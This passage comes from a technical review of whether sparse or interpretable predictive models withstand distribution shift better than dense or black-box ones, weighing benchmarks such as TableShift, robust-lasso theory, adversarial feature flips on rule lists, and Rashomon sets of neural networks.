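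The clearly causal models are a weak test of the claim about sparsity, because in seven tasks they did little more than predict the more common outcome. Such models would rarely be in a Rashomon set with the full models. The arguably causal models are a fairer test. Their drops in accuracy were indistinguishable from those of the full models in 15 of the 16 tasks, so leaving out the other features gave no visible protection against the shift.

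Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Only a few subsets, all in the task about pupils' answers, did significantly better on the shifted data than the full set. The subsets that did better all lacked the feature recording which skill a question tests. This is evidence against the idea that using fewer features helps regardless of which ones are kept. It is less relevant to the lasso, which tries to keep the useful features and drop the others.

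Algorithms that search for causes in the data did no better than the researchers' own selections. The method of Peters and colleagues, which searches for features with a stable relation to the outcome, returned causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

### Replies to the causal experiment

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features labelled causal were often the unstable ones. They looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. In the income task, place of birth and race were in the causal group, yet their relation to income changed considerably between populations. Many features outside that group barely changed, so leaving them out removed stable information.

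They also simulated an outcome that depends on one causal feature x and several non-causal features r:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise.

The linear models were trained on data with s = 1. The model with all the features did better when s stayed at 1 in the test data, but the model that used only x did better when s became −1, which reverses the relation between r and the outcome.

The simulation shows that the causal argument can work when its assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt had not denied this; they had asked for real data sets where causal selection does better, and the simulation is not one. The reply does weaken their experiment as a test of causes, since some of the features labelled causal probably shared hidden causes with the outcome. Its criticism also applies to anyone who chooses features by judgement. If researchers who consulted the literature picked unstable features, an analyst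 who trims a model by hand may do so too.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains the result by hidden variables whose distribution differs between populations. In its simulated example, the outcome rises with the input x within each population, but a hidden variable shifts the populations so that a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden variable improves predictions for a new population, even if that feature is not a cause of the outcome. In lending, recent credit applications might provide such information about job losses if the records do not include them. On this account, a model can need extra features to make up for variables missing from the table.

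These results conflict less with the California-to-Texas experiment than they seem. Severe restriction hurt performance there too, and moderate sparsity had a large advantage only over models with almost no penalty. Nastl and Hardt, by contrast, tuned all their models. Their income task also had only 23 features, compared with Aaronson and colleagues' 711 columns. Sparsity can help more when a table has many irrelevant or unstable columns and the alternative is a model with too small a penalty.

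### Interpretable models against black boxes

Direct comparisons are recent and mostly use artificial shifts. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, compared boosted trees with an additive model that has a curve for every feature and a surface for every pair of features. To create a shift, they used a search algorithm to find a region of each data set that was hard to predict from the rest, then trained on the rest and tested on that region. In most cases, the algorithm used a nearest-neighbour method to measure difficulty.

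The measure was R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. It fell less for the additive model on 18 of 22 data sets. The average advantage was 0.25, but two data sets account for much of it, and the median was 0.12. On laptop prices, the boosted trees' R² fell by 2.7 and the additive model's by 0.6. R² cannot exceed 1, so after that fall the boosted trees were far worse than always predicting the average price. On a data set about correcting weather forecasts, the additive model's R² fell more, by 0.87 against 0.20 for the boosted trees.

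The paper's statistical test compares the drops, not the final scores. A smooth curve may also suit this shift better than boosted trees do, because it can continue a trend across a gap in the data, while a tree predicts a constant value within each leaf. That advantage would come from smoothness rather than sparsity, since the additive model was not sparse. Ten features already give it ten curves and 45 surfaces.

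*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, on 216 real data sets. For regression, the researchers split the cases into quarters by outcome size, trained on three quarters and tested on the other. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two.

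In regression, the methods that were most accurate before the shift, including additive models, mostly stayed the most accurate after it. Decision trees and lasso models with polynomial terms lost rank, while the plain lasso tended to hold up better. Before the shift, the lasso and ordinary linear regression did not differ significantly in accuracy, though the lasso used fewer coefficients. This is close to the comparison needed to test the fourth claim, but the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so the result does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

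A simpler explanation for the trees' loss of rank is that a regression tree predicts averages of the outcomes it has seen. If the training data exclude the highest quarter of outcomes, a tree cannot predict any value in that quarter, but a linear model can. In classification, the rankings overlapped too much to show which methods were more robust. Optimal sparse trees were much smaller than ordinary trees and had similar accuracy before the shift, but they did not stand out after it.

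### Loans and hospitals over time

Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models suit fields where conditions keep changing, and tests this on loans and hospital records. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On loans from the website LendingClub, a large neural network's score fell from 0.720 to 0.681 in later years. The score for boosted trees fell by 0.020, while the score for a logistic regression with eight features chosen by experts rose by 0.020.

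Lukas also predicted deaths in intensive care, using 68,546 stays between 2008 and 2019. A neural network's score fell from 0.954 to 0.760, and its worst result was 0.740. A logistic regression with features chosen by experts scored 0.733, 0.716 and 0.739 in three successive periods. Lukas judges the simple model better because its score dropped less, but the network's worst score was slightly above the regression's best. The network's 0.954 was a training score, so its drop reflects overfitting as well as the shift.

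The hospital records all come from one institution in Boston, so they don't test how well a model works at another hospital. TableShift includes four hospital tasks with shifts between kinds of patient. Boosted trees lost 6.3 points of accuracy when predicting deaths in intensive care for patients with a different type of insurance, about six points each on readmission and sepsis, and 3.4 on length of stay in intensive care. TableShift did not test a clinical risk score on these tasks. Lukas says that basic clinical scores outperform deep learning under distribution shift, but he cites earlier work for this, and his own intensive-care results point the other way if one compares final scores. A better test would compare an established bedside score with a black box developed at the same hospitals, using data from hospitals that had no part in developing either, but none of the benchmarks described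 here does this.

Simple models do not always lose less performance over time than complex ones. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026), both linear models and boosted trees trained on human cells at day two of an experiment predicted poorly at day seven. Complex models also differ in how well they withstand shifts over time. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ordinary neural networks are fairly robust to these shifts, while networks that look up similar past cases lose much more performance.

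### Tabular foundation models

The 2023 benchmarks predate most tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on very many tables. Given a table of labelled cases, such a model predicts outcomes for new cases without further training. It can use every column, and nobody can follow its computation by hand, so it is nearly the opposite of a sparse model.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: home-equity loans, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. Two of the models needed too much memory for the turnout data. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift. Models that did better before the shift again tended to do better after it, so greater in-distribution accuracy still seems to carry over, at least in part.

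As with the taxi networks, models that scored almost the same on the training source could score differently elsewhere. On the loan data, scores ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74 before the shift and spread out more after it. Two versions of a model called TabICL went from the middle of the range to the top, and a model called Mitra fell furthest.

These results do not show that the new models are more robust than boosted trees. Boosted trees lost 22.6 points of accuracy on the same loan task in TableShift, but accuracy can fall a long way while AUROC stays the same if people who repay become rarer and nothing else changes. Loza and colleagues did not test boosted trees or sparse models alongside the foundation models.

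Other tests of these models also give mixed results. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results for TabPFN, one such model, in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Its accuracy averaged 79.6% when the training and test cases came from the same state and 78.2% when they came from different states. A newer version did 0.15 points better within states and 0.10 points better across them. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) covers 14 data sets, half of them made from images or text, and describes the losses of two recent foundation models as ranging from catastrophic to benign. An analyst therefore cannot judge how much accuracy to expect after a shift from the choice of model alone.

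### Missing and corrupted features

A shift can also remove a feature altogether, for example when a lender stops buying one credit bureau's reports. *TabFSBench* (2025) tests 24 models on 12 data sets by removing features after training and filling the gaps with averages. Most of the models did worse, and increasingly so as more features went missing. Language models adapted to tables were notably robust, but they were no more accurate than other models when few or no features were missing.

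When a feature is missing, a sparse model loses no accuracy if it does not use that feature, but may lose most of its accuracy if it does. A denser model may have other features that carry the same information. The benchmark contains no linear or sparse models, so its results cannot show whether sparsity helps or hurts on average.

Boosted trees do well when features remain but their values become unreliable. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) compares models that estimate one quantity from the readings of several sensors, some of which fail. Two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost (2.3) and CatBoost (2.6), had the best average ranks under corruption, without any special protection. Every method that made a neural network more robust also increased its error on clean data. One network's error grew relatively little under corruption, but that network was already among the least accurate on clean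 data.

### Sparsity at equal accuracy

An analyst choosing within a Rashomon set needs comparisons that vary sparsity while holding in-distribution accuracy fixed, but few studies make them. Three comparisons come close. The California-to-Texas experiment favours moderate sparsity, and the comparison with an extra language feature for Puerto Rico favours the larger set of features. The comparison of the lasso with ordinary linear regression suggests an advantage for the lasso, which may come from its smaller coefficients. The table lists these alongside the broader comparisons.

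| Study | Shift | Comparison | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | 15 real shifts | 19 methods, none sparse | Usually the model that was more accurate before the shift |
| Liu and colleagues | California to Puerto Rico | Boosted trees with and without one extra feature, tied in California | More features, by 8.3 points |
| Aaronson and colleagues | California to Texas | Logistic regression with 102 and 449 coefficients, nearly tied in California | Fewer features, by 0.6 points |
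| Nastl and Hardt | 16 real shifts | All features and causal features only | All features |
| Dimitriadis and colleagues | Regions removed from 22 data sets | Additive model with all pairs, and boosted trees | The additive model by size of drop, but it is not sparse |
| Billa and colleagues | Artificial changes in the outcome, 216 data sets | Interpretable methods only | The lasso over trees in regression; no clear order in classification |
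| Lukas | Loans over time | Logistic regression with eight features, boosted trees and a neural network | Logistic regression, by change in score |
| Lukas | Intensive care over time | Logistic regression and a neural network | Logistic regression by size of drop, the network by final score |
| Loza and colleagues | Three TableShift tasks | Nine tabular foundation models | Usually the model that was more accurate before the shift |
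| *TabFSBench* | Missing features, 12 data sets | 24 models, none linear or sparse | Does not test sparsity |
| *Reliable Virtual Sensing* | Corrupted sensor readings | Boosted trees and neural networks | Boosted trees |

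## When denser models are more robust

Fewer distribution shifts can affect a model that uses fewer features, which is why Aaronson and colleagues' theorem favours sparse rules. But a model with few features usually puts more weight on each, so a shift in one of them can hurt its performance more. When several features carry the same information, spreading the weight over all of them can be safer.

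### Ten noisy copies of one signal

Suppose an outcome is the sum of a hidden signal and noise with variance 20. The analyst has ten features, each equal to the signal plus its own independent noise of variance 1. Ten agencies estimating the same borrower's ability to repay would produce data roughly like this. A sparse model that uses one feature as its prediction has an expected squared error of 20 + 1 = 21. A dense model that averages all ten cuts the variance of the features' noise to a tenth, so its error is 20 + 0.1 = 20.1. The two errors are within 5% of each other, so the models tie at that relative tolerance.

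After training, some of the features start to read 3 too high. A one-feature model that uses such a feature gains 3² = 9 in squared error. If only one feature has shifted, the average moves by just 0.3 and gains 0.09. The table shows the expected error above the unavoidable 20:

| Features that read 3 too high | Average of ten | One feature, picked at random | One feature that stays stable |
|---|---|---|---|
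| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 7.39 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.10 | 10.0 | (none is stable) |

The average beats a randomly picked feature in every row. This holds for any pattern of shifts, because the squared error of an average of predictions is never larger than the average of their squared errors. The model that uses a stable feature beats the average only when four or more of the others have shifted.

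Sparsity therefore helps here when it picks the stable feature, but the analyst cannot tell from the training data which one that is. All ten features have the same distribution and the same relation to the outcome and to one another, so a method that uses only these data must rely on luck to find the stable one. To identify it, the analyst would need data from a second source or some knowledge of how the agencies work.

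The sparsity theorem gives a different impression because it depends only on whether a shift changes any feature a model uses, not on how much weight the model gives that feature. A shift in one random feature affects the one-feature model only a tenth of the time, but the damage is 9 when it does. The same shift always affects the average, but the damage is only 0.09.

The lasso wouldn't necessarily pick just one feature from these data. Its penalty is the same for one weight of 1 as for ten weights of 0.1, and the ten weights give a lower error, so with unlimited data it uses all ten equally. With few cases, chance differences make it keep some and drop others. In *Bad estimation, good prediction*, Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025) studied a model of this kind for genetic and other molecular data, in which many measurements reflect shared hidden variables. They proved that the lasso's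 sparse rules can predict well even when the true coefficients are not sparse at all, and derived a bound on the prediction error that falls as the number of features grows. They warn that the selected features may have no special biological significance. For the same reason, an accurate sparse model of such data is weak evidence that its features are the stable ones.

### Features that disappear after training

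Spreading the weight across features also helps when one goes missing. Suppose the signal in the example has mean zero and variance 16, and a fault sets one feature to zero. A model that relied on this feature alone now predicts zero for everyone, and its error rises from 21 to 36. The average still recovers nine tenths of the signal, so its error rises only from 20.1 to 20.25.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers to withstand the worst such loss. They code the outcome y as +1 or −1. A support vector machine's usual loss on a case is max(0, 1 − y w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. They replace it with

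max(0, 1 − y w·x + s),

where s is the sum of the K largest products y wⱼxⱼ. These are the K features that contribute most to the right answer for that case, so the loss shows how the classifier would do without them. To keep s small, the classifier cannot let any K features supply most of the score. Although the worst K features differ from case to case, the training problem remains one that standard software can solve efficiently.

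In an artificial test with 20 features, one was much more informative than the rest. As it went missing more often, the ordinary support vector machine's error rose, while the robust classifier's error stayed roughly constant. In another test, both methods were trained on 50 images of each of two handwritten digits, and then up to 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted at random. Both got worse, but the robust classifier less so. On a public collection of spam emails, the robust classifier did better even when no features were missing. On a second collection, with 185 words as features, its advantage lasted until about 20 of them were missing.

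These experiments show that evenly spread weights can be safer than uneven ones. They do not compare sparse models with dense ones, because neither method was designed to select a few features. In the digit tests, Globerson and Roweis tuned both methods on held-out images with the same deletions as the test images, which an analyst could not do without knowing what kind of deletions to expect.

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, object to sparsity directly. They write that it makes a classifier "more susceptible to adversarial feature-corrupting noise", and they cap the size of every weight so that the classifier has to use many features. To illustrate this, they created 1,000 cases with 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and added two more features that were exact copies of the resulting label. They trained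 on half the cases and removed the copies from the other half:

| Copies of the label removed | Support vector machine, test error | Capped weights, test error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 47.7% | 22% |

The lowest possible error without the copies is about 20%. The support vector machine withstood the loss of one copy because it put weight on both. A model sparse enough to use only one copy would have done no better than chance without it. However, Dekel and Shamir gave the capped method an advantage by specifying in advance that the two copies were ten times as valuable as the other features, and by setting the amount of feature loss it had to withstand to exactly those two.

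### Many weak effects

The ten features in the first example are redundant, but in other data many features each have their own small effect on the outcome, and a sparse model has to leave some of these effects out. The 2024 textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* recommends the ridge penalty for such cases and says that it can easily outperform the lasso. *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2011) does not assume sparsity and reports that ridge regression is nearly optimal for predicting new cases if the analyst knows, or can estimate well, how the features vary together.

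Such omissions can cause large errors after a shift. Suppose an outcome depends on 100 independent features, each with mean 0, variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, plus noise of variance 20. With enough data to estimate the coefficients, a model with all 100 features has a mean squared error of 20. A model with ten of them has an error of 20.9, so the two again tie within 5%. If each of the other 90 features later rises by 0.5, the outcome rises by 4.5. The full model predicts this rise, but the sparse model does not, so the sparse model's mean squared error increases by about 20.

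The result differs from the first example because the kind of shift differs. In that example, a feature is recorded as 3 too high while the outcome stays the same, so the error doesn't affect a model that ignores the feature. Here the distribution of the features changes but their relation to the outcome does not (a covariate shift), and the model needs the features to predict changes in the outcome.

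### Small changes to the inputs

Many shifts are small changes in the values a model receives, such as measurement errors or a fraudster's adjustments to an application. How far these can move a linear model's score depends on its weights and on which changes are possible. Let η (eta) be the size of the change allowed:

| Change allowed | Most the score can move | One weight of 1 | Ten weights of 0.1 |
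|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature by up to η | η × sum of the absolute weights (1-norm) | η | η |
| Changes with squares that add up to at most η² | η × root of the sum of squared weights (2-norm) | η | 0.32η |
| Changes with absolute sizes that add up to at most η | η × largest absolute weight | η | 0.1η |

In the last row, the most harmful change applies the whole permitted amount to the feature with the largest weight, so concentrating the weight makes a model less robust. In the first row, every feature can change by the full amount at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help. The dense model in this table is never less robust than the sparse one, but other dense models can be. For example, five weights of 0.3 and five of −0.1 also add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 2, so changing every feature by up to η can move the score by 2η. A weakly penalised regression can produce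 such weights when its features are strongly correlated.

Experiments with linear classifiers roughly follow this pattern. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found that sparser linear classifiers tended to be more robust when every feature could change a little. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited instead, as in the second row, they were about as robust as dense ones or slightly less so. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) studies attackers who disguise harmful software or messages to get past a filter. Earlier researchers had suggested evenly spread weights as a defence, but sparse weights need less computation and are easier to interpret. The paper proposes a penalty for tuning the trade-off between security and sparsity.

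### The lasso as a robust regression

A theorem by Xu and colleagues appears to support sparsity more strongly. It states that the lasso is exactly the regression that does best against a certain kind of worst-case disturbance. Let y be the list of outcomes in the training data, X the table of features and w the weights. An opponent who knows w may add a disturbance δⱼ to each column j of the table, as long as its Euclidean length is at most cⱼ. The worst length of the resulting list of errors is

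‖y − Xw‖ + c₁|w₁| + c₂|w₂| + … ,

so minimising the worst case means minimising this sum. If all the limits are equal and the columns are on the same scale, this is the lasso. (The usual lasso squares the first term, but this only changes the strength of the penalty.) With 10,000 cases, a limit of 10 lets the opponent move every value in a column by 0.1, or a single value by 10.

The proof is short:

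1. The disturbances change the list of errors from y − Xw to y − Xw − w₁δ₁ − w₂δ₂ − … .
2. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so the list gets longer by at most c₁|w₁| + c₂|w₂| + … .
3. The opponent can reach this limit by giving each δⱼ its full length and pointing it along the existing errors, with the sign that makes them larger.

The theorem also explains why the lasso sets weights to zero. Xu and colleagues show that a feature gets no weight if some allowed disturbance would make it useless, for instance because its column is nearly unrelated to the outcome and to the features in use. Protecting against these disturbances therefore tends to produce a sparse model. But a model that is sparse for another reason, such as a limit on the number of features, may not have this protection.

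The penalty depends on how the disturbances are limited. The lasso's opponent can disturb every feature at once, each up to its own limit. If the disturbances instead share one limit on the sum of their squared lengths, the penalty becomes the 2-norm of the weights, which does not generally set any of them to zero. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) credits this result to El Ghaoui and Lebret. If the shared limit is on the sum of the lengths, a general version of the theorem gives a penalty on the largest weight, which favours spreading weight across features, as Dekel and Shamir do. An analyst who expects only a few features to go wrong therefore has reason to prefer a dense model.

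In the ten-feature example, the average does better than the one-feature model even on the lasso's criterion. The root mean squared error is 4.58 for the one-feature model and 4.48 for the average. If every value can move by up to 0.1, the worst case adds 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights to this error. That is 0.1 for both models, so the average still has the lower error.

The guarantee also covers only disturbances within the chosen limits, and setting large limits can reduce accuracy. To prepare for a shift of 3 in every feature, the analyst would have to let every value move by 3. With a signal variance of 16, the best model by this criterion then gives all ten features zero weight and predicts the mean for everyone, with an error of 36. If outcomes can also move by a bounded amount, every model's worst case increases by the same constant, which doesn't help the analyst choose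 between models. So a bank that expects a recession to change who defaults can't use the theorem to decide which features to drop.

### Overturning a short rule list

Hsu and colleagues argue that a single sparse model is inherently fragile, and they prove this for rule lists. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule whose condition holds decides the case. Their Theorem 4.2 assumes that all features are yes-or-no, that the first rule predicts "no", and that each rule gives the more common answer among the cases it decides. Let l be the largest number of tests in any condition and I the position of the first rule that predicts "yes". If an attacker can flip up to l + I − 1 features in each case, the error rate rises by at least

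(n₊ − n̄₊) / n,

where n is the number of cases, n₊ the number whose true answer is "yes", and n̄₊ the number of those that the rules before rule I decide. If every condition is a single test, one flip per case is enough.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 300 defaulted, and uses this list:

1. If the borrower has no missed payments, predict repayment.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed 40% of income, predict default.
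3. Otherwise, predict repayment.

If 60 of the defaulters had no missed payments, flipping one feature per borrower can raise the error rate by at least 24 percentage points.

The proof concerns the cases that get past the rules before rule I. If the true answer is "yes", the attacker flips at most l features to satisfy the first rule, which predicts "no". If the true answer is "no", the attacker flips up to l features to satisfy rule I, which predicts "yes", and, if necessary, one more for each of the I − 1 earlier rules so that none of them applies. The attacker can therefore make every correct answer from rule I onwards wrong. There are at least as many such correct answers as true "yes" cases reaching rule I, because each rule predicts the more common answer among the cases it decides.

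Hsu and colleagues listed the good trees of depth four or less for COMPAS, the FICO credit data and a data set on credit card defaults, then attacked each tree separately with one flip per case. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 points of accuracy. The exception, a tree for the credit card data, may have made the same prediction for everyone.

These results show that small logical models can be fragile, but not that denser models are less fragile, because neither the theorem nor the experiment includes a denser model. The theorem also links fragility only loosely to a list's length. When each condition is a single test, one flip is enough to change a prediction however long the list is, so the weakness comes from letting one test decide a case. A vote among many overlapping features would be harder to overturn, for the same reason that changing one of ten numbers moves their average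 by only a tenth as much.

Hsu and colleagues also assume that the right answer stays the same after a flip. This makes sense if a fraudster hides a missed payment. But if the borrower really has no missed payments, the risk is lower and a good model should predict that. A model that no single flip could affect would often be ignoring useful information.

### Switching to another good model

When an attack defeats one model, an institution that has kept its Rashomon set can switch to another member, which Hsu and colleagues call reactive robustness. For linear models, they calculate how well an attack carries over. Suppose an attacker chooses changes of Euclidean length η to do the most harm to a model with weights v. These changes reduce another model's margin, meaning how far its score is on the correct side, by

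η ‖w‖ cos(w, v),

where w contains the other model's weights and the cosine is 1 if the two weight vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the ten-feature example, an attack on the model that uses the first feature has no effect on a model that uses the second, and it moves the average by only 0.1η. Several sparse models that use different features can therefore give an institution the redundancy that each of them lacks.

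They tested this with sparse trees on six data sets, whose Rashomon sets contained between 100,000 and 1.5 million trees on average. They altered cases to fool the best tree and measured how many of these the other trees got right. Trees whose predictions on the original data differed more from the best tree's usually did better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six. The correlation was weaker on the Adult income and bank marketing data, possibly because the trees there were too alike.

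Part of this trend follows from the test's design, because with yes-or-no outcomes, any tree that disagrees with the attacked tree on a case the attacked tree gets wrong must be right. The experiment also shows that disagreement on the original data predicts disagreement on the altered cases. To find a tree that withstands the attack, the institution also needs some altered cases with known outcomes, and a lender may wait two years for those outcomes.

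An attacker might respond by targeting several trees at once. Hsu and colleagues tried this with up to ten trees, chosen to differ from one another, on samples of 100 cases. As the number of targets grew, the attack did less damage to each, because few changes could fool them all. The search took too long to continue beyond ten trees.

Switching models sometimes restores less than half of the lost accuracy. In a test on animal photographs with ten neural networks built on a shared base, an attack cut the targeted network's accuracy from 97% to 44%. The other nine averaged 62% accuracy on the same altered images, so switching recovered about a third of the loss.

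This protection also reduces privacy if outsiders see the models. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 cases and ran DRAFT, a program designed to reconstruct training data, on as many as 200 of them. The reconstructions became more accurate as DRAFT received more trees, and trees that differed more from one another revealed more. The smallest tree on its own revealed less than the largest, but a collection of the smallest trees eventually revealed more than a collection of the largest, so sparsity did not protect privacy in a large collection. Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping a varied set inside the institution and disclosing few of its members. This limits the leak but does not remove it, because outsiders may still learn something about each model the institution uses.

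### Seeing and repairing a failing feature

Defenders of readable models can reply that people can see which features such a model uses, notice when one fails and replace it. In the ten-feature example, an analyst who finds that the chosen feature reads 3 too high can switch to another, lowering the expected error from 30 back to 21.

Rudin gives some evidence from her manhole project in New York. Because her team used logistic regression, they could discuss the models with the power company's engineers, whose comments helped them find problems in the data and refine the question. She writes that interpretability "had led to more overall accuracy". This is an anecdote without figures, and it concerns developing a model rather than repairing one after a shift. It also supports readability more than sparsity, since an average of ten features is easy to read too. Dropping the shifted feature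 from that average gives an error of about 20.11, still lower than the repaired one-feature model's.

A sparse model's failure is easier to notice, but mostly because it does more damage. When its only feature reads 3 too high, its predictions are off by 3 on average, and about ten known outcomes are enough to detect this. A model that averages ten such features is off by only 0.3 when one of them has the same fault, which takes about 900 outcomes to detect. Until someone notices, the sparse model's mean squared error is 30 and the averaging model's is 20.19. A lender that collects several estimates, unlike one that collects only one, can also compare them to help locate the fault without any outcomes. If one agency's estimates rise by 3 and the other nine stay the same, the analyst can tell that the agency has changed and not the borrowers.

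People can also diagnose a shift without replacing the black box. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the existing model and fit a correction to its predictions on cases from the new population:

new prediction = old model's prediction + a sum of simple terms in the features.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the terms are added on the log-odds scale. A lasso penalty sets most terms to zero, and the remaining ones show which features' relation to the outcome has changed. The old model can be of any kind.

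Tests of the method used three sets of hospital records with artificial outcomes, so the changed features were known. The method typically ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one more than 90% of the time, and usually did clearly better than three other methods. The test suits the method, because the artificial shifts were additive changes in selected features, as the method assumes. Like most repairs, the method also needs outcomes from the new population. The sparsity that helps here is in the change rather than the model, so the prediction can depend on hundreds of features as long as the change affects only a few.

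Neither Rudin nor Lyu and colleagues compared how quickly or how well people repair readable models and black boxes after a shift. Such a comparison would have to count the errors each model makes before anyone repairs it, because that is when depending on one feature can do the most harm.

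## Whether the argument carries over to neural networks

A small decision tree is usually readable, but a neural network can be very sparse and still unreadable. If an analyst sets 99% of a network's million weights to zero, the remaining 10,000 can still connect every input to the output. A network can also keep all its weights but activate only a few of its units (the small processing elements that the weights connect) for any one input. Different inputs activate different units, so a reader would still have to understand all of them. In a third kind of sparsity, the output depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, as in the subspace juntas of Aaronson and colleagues. Each sum can still mix every pixel of an image, and the function applied to the sums can be just as complicated as in a network without this sparsity. The sparsity theorem gives protection only for this third kind,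 and only if the shift does not affect the relevant sums.

The case for a simple model is also weaker here because it relies on noise in the outcomes, and Rudin counts images and language among the problems with little such noise.

### How many networks tie

Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set of a neural network. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) sampled it by training the same network 100 times while varying one source of randomness and fixing the others. The sources were the initial weights, the order of the training cases, and dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. In a fourth condition, all three varied. They repeated this for five data sets and four batch sizes (the number of cases per training step), training 8,000 networks in total. Three of the data sets were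 tables, such as acoustic measurements of spoken letters, and two were image collections. They counted a network as good if its test accuracy was within a tolerance of the best in its pool of 100, and the tolerance ranged from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

On tabular data, the Rashomon sets were usually smallest when the initial weights varied and largest when the data order varied. On the spoken letters, with batches of 32, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points across initial weights, 1.2 across data orders and 0.9 across dropout patterns. A wider spread means that fewer networks come close to the best one, which makes the set smaller.

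The smaller sets, made by varying initial weights, had higher ambiguity (the share of cases on which members disagree) than the larger sets made by varying data order or dropout, even though adding a network to a set can never lower its ambiguity. Networks with different initial weights also tended to rely on different features, even where their predictions agreed. Varying all three sources together gave results close to those from varying initial weights alone.

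The source of randomness mattered less for images than for tables. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, good networks disagreed on up to about half of the test images, although the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.5 points. The study used different architectures for images and tables, so either the data or the architecture could explain the difference. All the networks in a pool were the same size and had no limit on their weights or features, so their similar accuracy is not evidence that a simple network would do as well.

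### Small weights and unseen combinations

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* that, among networks that fit the training data equally well, the simplest is the one that generalises. They began with an image generator that drew circles varying in background, colour and size. Each property had two values, giving eight combinations. The generator was trained on only four of these but drew the other four correctly.

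To study this more closely, they replaced the pictures with points near the corners of a cube, such as (0, 1, 0), and trained a two-layer network to return its input unchanged. The network was trained on 400 examples near four corners, and it also gave the right answers near the other four. For comparison, they trained networks on the same four corners plus 400 examples near the others with altered outputs. For example, inputs near (1, 1, 0) might be paired with outputs near (0, 0, 1). All the networks fitted the original four corners, but the ones trained on altered outputs had larger weights, measured by the sum of their squares.

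The comparison shows that returning the input takes smaller weights than these distorted alternatives, but not that small weights caused the generalisation, because the networks that failed to generalise had to fit 400 extra examples that broke the pattern. A network with small weights also isn't necessarily sparse, since it can still have many of them.

Their theory covers models with parameters β and a simplicity measure R(β), such as the sum of squared weights. The learner minimises

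training loss + λR(β).

The theory assumes a covariate shift and a model class that contains the truth, β*. It measures success by how much the learned model's loss on the shifted data exceeds that of β*, and distinguishes two regimes:

- **Constant gap:** every other model that does equally well on the training source has an R at least Δ higher than the truth. With n training cases, the excess loss then falls roughly as 1/n. Part of the bound grows as 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples that part.
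- **Vanishing gap:** rivals can be almost as simple as the truth, but a rival whose R is higher by Δ must have parameters within Δ^τ of β*, where τ is at least 9. The excess loss then falls roughly as n^(−1 + 2/(3τ)). At τ = 9, ten times as much data cuts it by a factor of about 8.4, compared with 10 in the constant-gap regime.

The vanishing-gap condition conflicts with the paper's assumption that R is smooth. If the rivals form a continuous surface around the truth, moving a small distance along it changes R by at most a constant times that distance. A rival with a small gap Δ is therefore at least Δ divided by that constant away, which is much more than Δ⁹. As stated, then, the second theorem covers only cases with a constant gap.

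Both theorems also assume that the true model is the simplest of those that fit the training source best. Data from that source cannot confirm this assumption, because these models differ only on inputs the source never produces. The assumption may be false, as in the X-ray example, where the simplest rule uses the type of machine.

### When the simplest feature is spurious

Harshay Shah and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that training can favour simple features even when they are spurious. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each training image. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The networks classified new images paired the same way almost perfectly. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy fell to chance, but randomising the photographs made almost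 no difference. The networks had learned the digit, which is easier to recognise, and ignored the vehicle.

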